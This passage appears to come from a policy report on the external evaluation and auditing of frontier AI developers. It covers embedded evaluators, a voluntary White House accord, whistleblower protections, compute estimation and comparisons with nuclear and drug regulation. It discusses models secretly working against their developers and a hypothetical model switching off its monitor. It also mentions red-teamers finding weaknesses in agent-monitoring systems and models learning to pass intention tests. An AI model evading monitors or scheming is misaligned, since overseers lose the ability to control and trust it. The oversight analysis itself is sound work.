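SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the parts of Anthropic's August risk report on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic may expand SecureBio's rights later, but until then the company could stop it from publishing an unwelcome conclusion. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face in October.

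#### OpenAI

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November, two months after Sam Altman matched Anthropic's promise: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each receives the resources that OpenAI thinks its evaluation needs, which can include source code, training data, monitoring systems and copies of a model saved during training. TheZvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but argues that access on these terms falls short of what Altman promised. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase, so it could still widen them.

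The first assessments focus on models during training and internal use, where outsiders know least. Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers. It will assess four claims: that training did not reward this behaviour, that determined testing does not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Goodfire's researchers will study what happens inside a model's network during training.

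The claim about internal use will be especially hard to establish. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only when it reviewed billions of past runs, so Apollo will depend on how complete the company's records are and how well it can search them.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not request removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

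Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a model once tried to switch off its monitor. If the records show the attempt, Apollo can report it. If the records are missing and OpenAI declines to confirm the story, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined and that this limits Apollo's conclusions. The rule protects the company from faulty memories and office rumours, but it also makes unrecorded problems the hardest to report.

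#### Can six people check a frontier developer?

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs welcomes METR's access to Anthropic but says that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic has compared its evaluators to bank examiners, but Krell replies that large banks get teams of resident examiners who rotate and follow procedures developed over decades. He expects METR's staff to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents.

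A simple calculation supports his concern. Suppose a company's work falls into 100 areas, five of which contain a serious problem, and the evaluators have time to examine 20 areas chosen at random. On average they will find one of the five problems, and about a third of the time they will find none. Outsiders can therefore learn much more from a small team's critical report than from a clean one.

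Evaluators can improve their odds by looking first where a failure would do the most harm. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several new weaknesses. In October METR reported in its *Updates* that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had done the same at OpenAI, also in three weeks and with similar results. So one or two outsiders can find faults that a company's own staff have missed.

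The new teams are also larger than earlier ones. METR's study of Anthropic's progress took about 28 person-weeks, while Apollo's six-person team will spend about 100 person-weeks at OpenAI if everyone works full time.

### The White House Accord's auditors

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers more companies than the embedded evaluators do. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it is voluntary. Microsoft did not sign, although it lets CAISI test its models.

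The companies agreed to four layers of checks. Each company monitors its models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure staff fix any problems. The monitoring must cover training as well as deployment, so it includes models the company never releases. In this respect the accord is broader than laws that take effect at release.

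The auditor's task is narrow. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the auditor assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". If a company designed its system with careful monitoring of its coding agents but very little of the model that launches experiments, an auditor could truthfully say that everything operates as intended.

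The accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Companies will meet regularly to agree on standards. Until they agree, one company could hire a demanding evaluator and another a lenient one, and both would have complied with the accord. None of the four layers requires a company to publish the auditor's findings, and there is no penalty for breaking the accord.

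The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Illinois has already done part of this by requiring yearly audits, starting in 2028.

OpenAI says its four agreements with evaluators fulfil its commitments under the accord. TheZvi finds this plausible, but notes that OpenAI's announcement didn't mention Altman's stronger promise. A company can therefore satisfy the accord while giving evaluators less access than Anthropic has given METR.

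### Employees who report concerns

Employees often know about a problem before outsiders can detect it, and they can tell an investigator which document to ask for. In practice, they are better protected when they talk to the government than when they talk to the public.

California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against certain employees who report a serious danger. These employees can report to the attorney general, federal authorities or a manager with power to deal with the problem. Large developers must also have an internal channel for anonymous reports and must send monthly updates to the person who made the report. Employees who suffer retaliation can sue, and if they win, a court can order the company to pay their legal costs.

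These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher would usually qualify, but an engineer who trains models might not. The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Older California law protects employees in any job who report a suspected legal violation to the authorities.

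An engineer might discover that an internal model has doubled the pace of research and that the company has told nobody. Faster research isn't a catastrophic risk under SB 53, and the company's silence may be legal. Neither law offers the engineer much protection unless they can connect the speed-up to a listed danger or a broken rule.

SB 53 also doesn't protect employees who speak to journalists, as Mills' sources did. In January 2026, Kwon and Casper found no whistleblower protections in New York's law. Nobody can yet judge how well California's protections work, because the attorney general's first yearly report on employees' warnings isn't due until 2027.

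Embedded evaluators could give staff a safer way to raise concerns, especially if staff can talk to them without a manager present. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews, NDTV reported. Employees would still have to trust that a published finding couldn't be traced to them, which is difficult if only five people worked on an experiment.

### Estimating a training run from its hardware

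Training a large model takes too much hardware and electricity to hide completely. Outsiders can use satellite photographs, building permits, power contracts and chip sales to estimate how many chips a data centre holds. They can then calculate the largest training run that it could complete:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second × utilisation × time in seconds

Utilisation is the share of the chips' maximum speed that the developer actually achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Suppose a company has 200,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and runs them at 35% utilisation for 100 days. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so:

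200,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 8,640,000 ≈ 6 × 10^26 operations

If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, the site needs about 280 megawatts. An outsider could also estimate the number of chips from the power supply, but would have to know which chips they were. A newer chip might do twice as much work with the same electricity, which would double the estimate of the site's computing power.

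Utilisation and time are harder to observe than buildings. At 25% utilisation for 60 days, the same chips would perform 2.6 × 10^26 operations. At 50% for 150 days, they would perform 1.3 × 10^27, five times as many. The company could also use some of the chips for other work. If it used 44% of them to serve customers, as OpenAI reportedly did with its computing power in 2025, the original estimate would fall to 3.4 × 10^26 operations.

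Even a rough estimate can help a regulator. All of these figures are above 10^26, the size at which the state laws begin to cover a model. California could use them to decide which companies to ask about their models, including those with no public product. An estimate would not prove that a company had trained such a model, because the company could have split its computing power among many small experiments.

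The size of a training run also doesn't show what the model can do. If algorithms keep becoming about three times as efficient each year, a developer could match the model in the example with 2 × 10^26 operations a year later and about 0.7 × 10^26 a year after that, which is below the states' threshold. Alternatively, a year later the developer could use the same chips for another 100 days and get the equivalent of 1.8 × 10^27 operations with the original algorithms.

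Outsiders can use hardware estimates to work out the most computing a company can do, but they need access to the model or its test results to learn what the company has gained from it. Anthropic is a real example. The Indian Express reported that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, so someone with perfect knowledge of the company's training runs, but nothing else, would probably have expected steady progress.

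### How independent are the evaluators?

A developer chooses its own evaluators, and a voluntary arrangement can end. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Its current partners meet this standard to different degrees.

METR takes no payment for its assessments, but OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic have given it free use of their models, according to METR's *Featured Research*. METR could probably afford to pay for that use, since it announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But it can't buy access to an unreleased model, so it still depends on the companies' goodwill to do this work.

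Accenture has closer commercial ties to Anthropic, which pays it directly for its evaluation work and already runs a joint business group with it. In an open letter reported by Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture is too large to need the fee, but a harsh report could damage a valuable partnership.

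Financial auditors face a similar conflict, since the companies they audit pay them. American law has therefore barred them since 2002 from selling many other services to the listed companies they audit, and a public board inspects their work. Anthropic is now a listed company, so the people who check its accounts face stricter rules than those who check its models.

Staff also move between developers, evaluators and the government. Paul Christiano, for example, worked at OpenAI, founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began, and later led AI safety work at the US AI Safety Institute. People who make these moves know what to look for and which explanations to distrust, but they may also be assessing old friends or future employers, as with the METR researcher who had discussed a job with Anthropic. A waiting period between jobs would reduce this conflict of interest, but few people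 have the necessary skills, so a long wait might leave evaluators short of staff.

Publicly funded evaluators don't need a developer's money, but they may have small budgets. Congress allowed the AI Safety Institute to spend up to $10 million in 2024, about a seventh of what METR later raised in six months. On a budget that small, an evaluator can struggle to match developers' salaries or buy enough computing power for demanding tests.

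The best evidence of METR's independence is that it has criticised Anthropic in public and kept its access. After its review of the February 2026 risk report, METR published both the original and an updated version and said it expected Anthropic to revise the report accordingly. In November it said Anthropic's public report for August understated the company's acceleration. These cases involve only one evaluator and one developer, and neither criticism forced Anthropic to delay a product. It would be a much harder test if an evaluator found a reason to cancel a major release.

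#### Why not publish the evidence?

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity, worries that talk of auditing is premature. A financial auditor compares a company's books with accepted rules, but there is no accepted method for measuring whether a powerful AI might try to escape human control. A model may score well on a test of its intentions because training taught it to pass that kind of test. Companies also rarely make safety claims precise enough for anyone to verify.

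If she is right, an evaluator's verdict is an expert opinion, and other experts need the evidence to challenge it. Two careful teams could examine the same model and disagree, and the public would have no way to choose between them. Publishing the evidence would also help researchers develop the standards that auditors lack.

Anthropic replies that some of the evidence is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors, so trusted evaluators should examine it on everyone else's behalf. This argument is weaker for evidence about whether a model behaves well, because a test's design and results may reveal little about how to build a competing model. However, publishing the test could allow a later model to learn to recognise it.

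Even trusted evaluators can leak information by accident, so each one a company admits adds a security risk. Attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models in March 2026, and in May they tried to reach internal data through a part of its network that METR had mistakenly exposed. METR (2026) believes they obtained no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near misses and increased its security spending.

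### Comparisons with nuclear power and medicines

In other dangerous industries, regulators don't need a company's invitation to check its work. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at nuclear power plants, where they have real-time access to monitoring data. Drug companies must submit trial plans and results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before and during testing. Kwon and Casper use both examples to show that regulators can inspect a company's work long before the public uses its product.

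These agencies also show that industry can help pay for inspection, so it doesn't have to rely on a small public budget. The nuclear commission recovers most of its costs through fees from the companies it regulates, and drug companies pay for part of the FDA's work. Industry money threatens independence less when the law sets the fee and the government chooses the inspector. Both agencies routinely handle trade secrets, so confidentiality is no reason to keep officials out of AI companies.

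The comparison with nuclear power is weakest on measurement. Engineers agree on safe temperatures and pressures for a given reactor design, and an inspector can read both from instruments. An AI inspector would have no such instrument for detecting whether a model is trying to deceive its developer. A reactor also has clear boundaries, but it can be hard to say where an internal AI system ends because, as Kwon and Casper note, it can call on other systems and alter the code they depend on.

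Medicines are a closer comparison in one way, because drug regulators also judge products whose effects nobody fully understands. They rely on controlled trials, but a trial tests a drug for a particular disease at a particular dose. A general AI model can do thousands of jobs, and giving it a new tool can change what it can do. No trial could cover all these uses in advance.

Drug regulators also have power over a company because an unapproved drug earns almost nothing. A developer can profit from an AI model without selling it, so a regulator that could only block releases would have little power over a company willing to keep its best model internal. The regulator would also need the authority to restrict internal use, much as the FDA can stop a drug trial before it begins.
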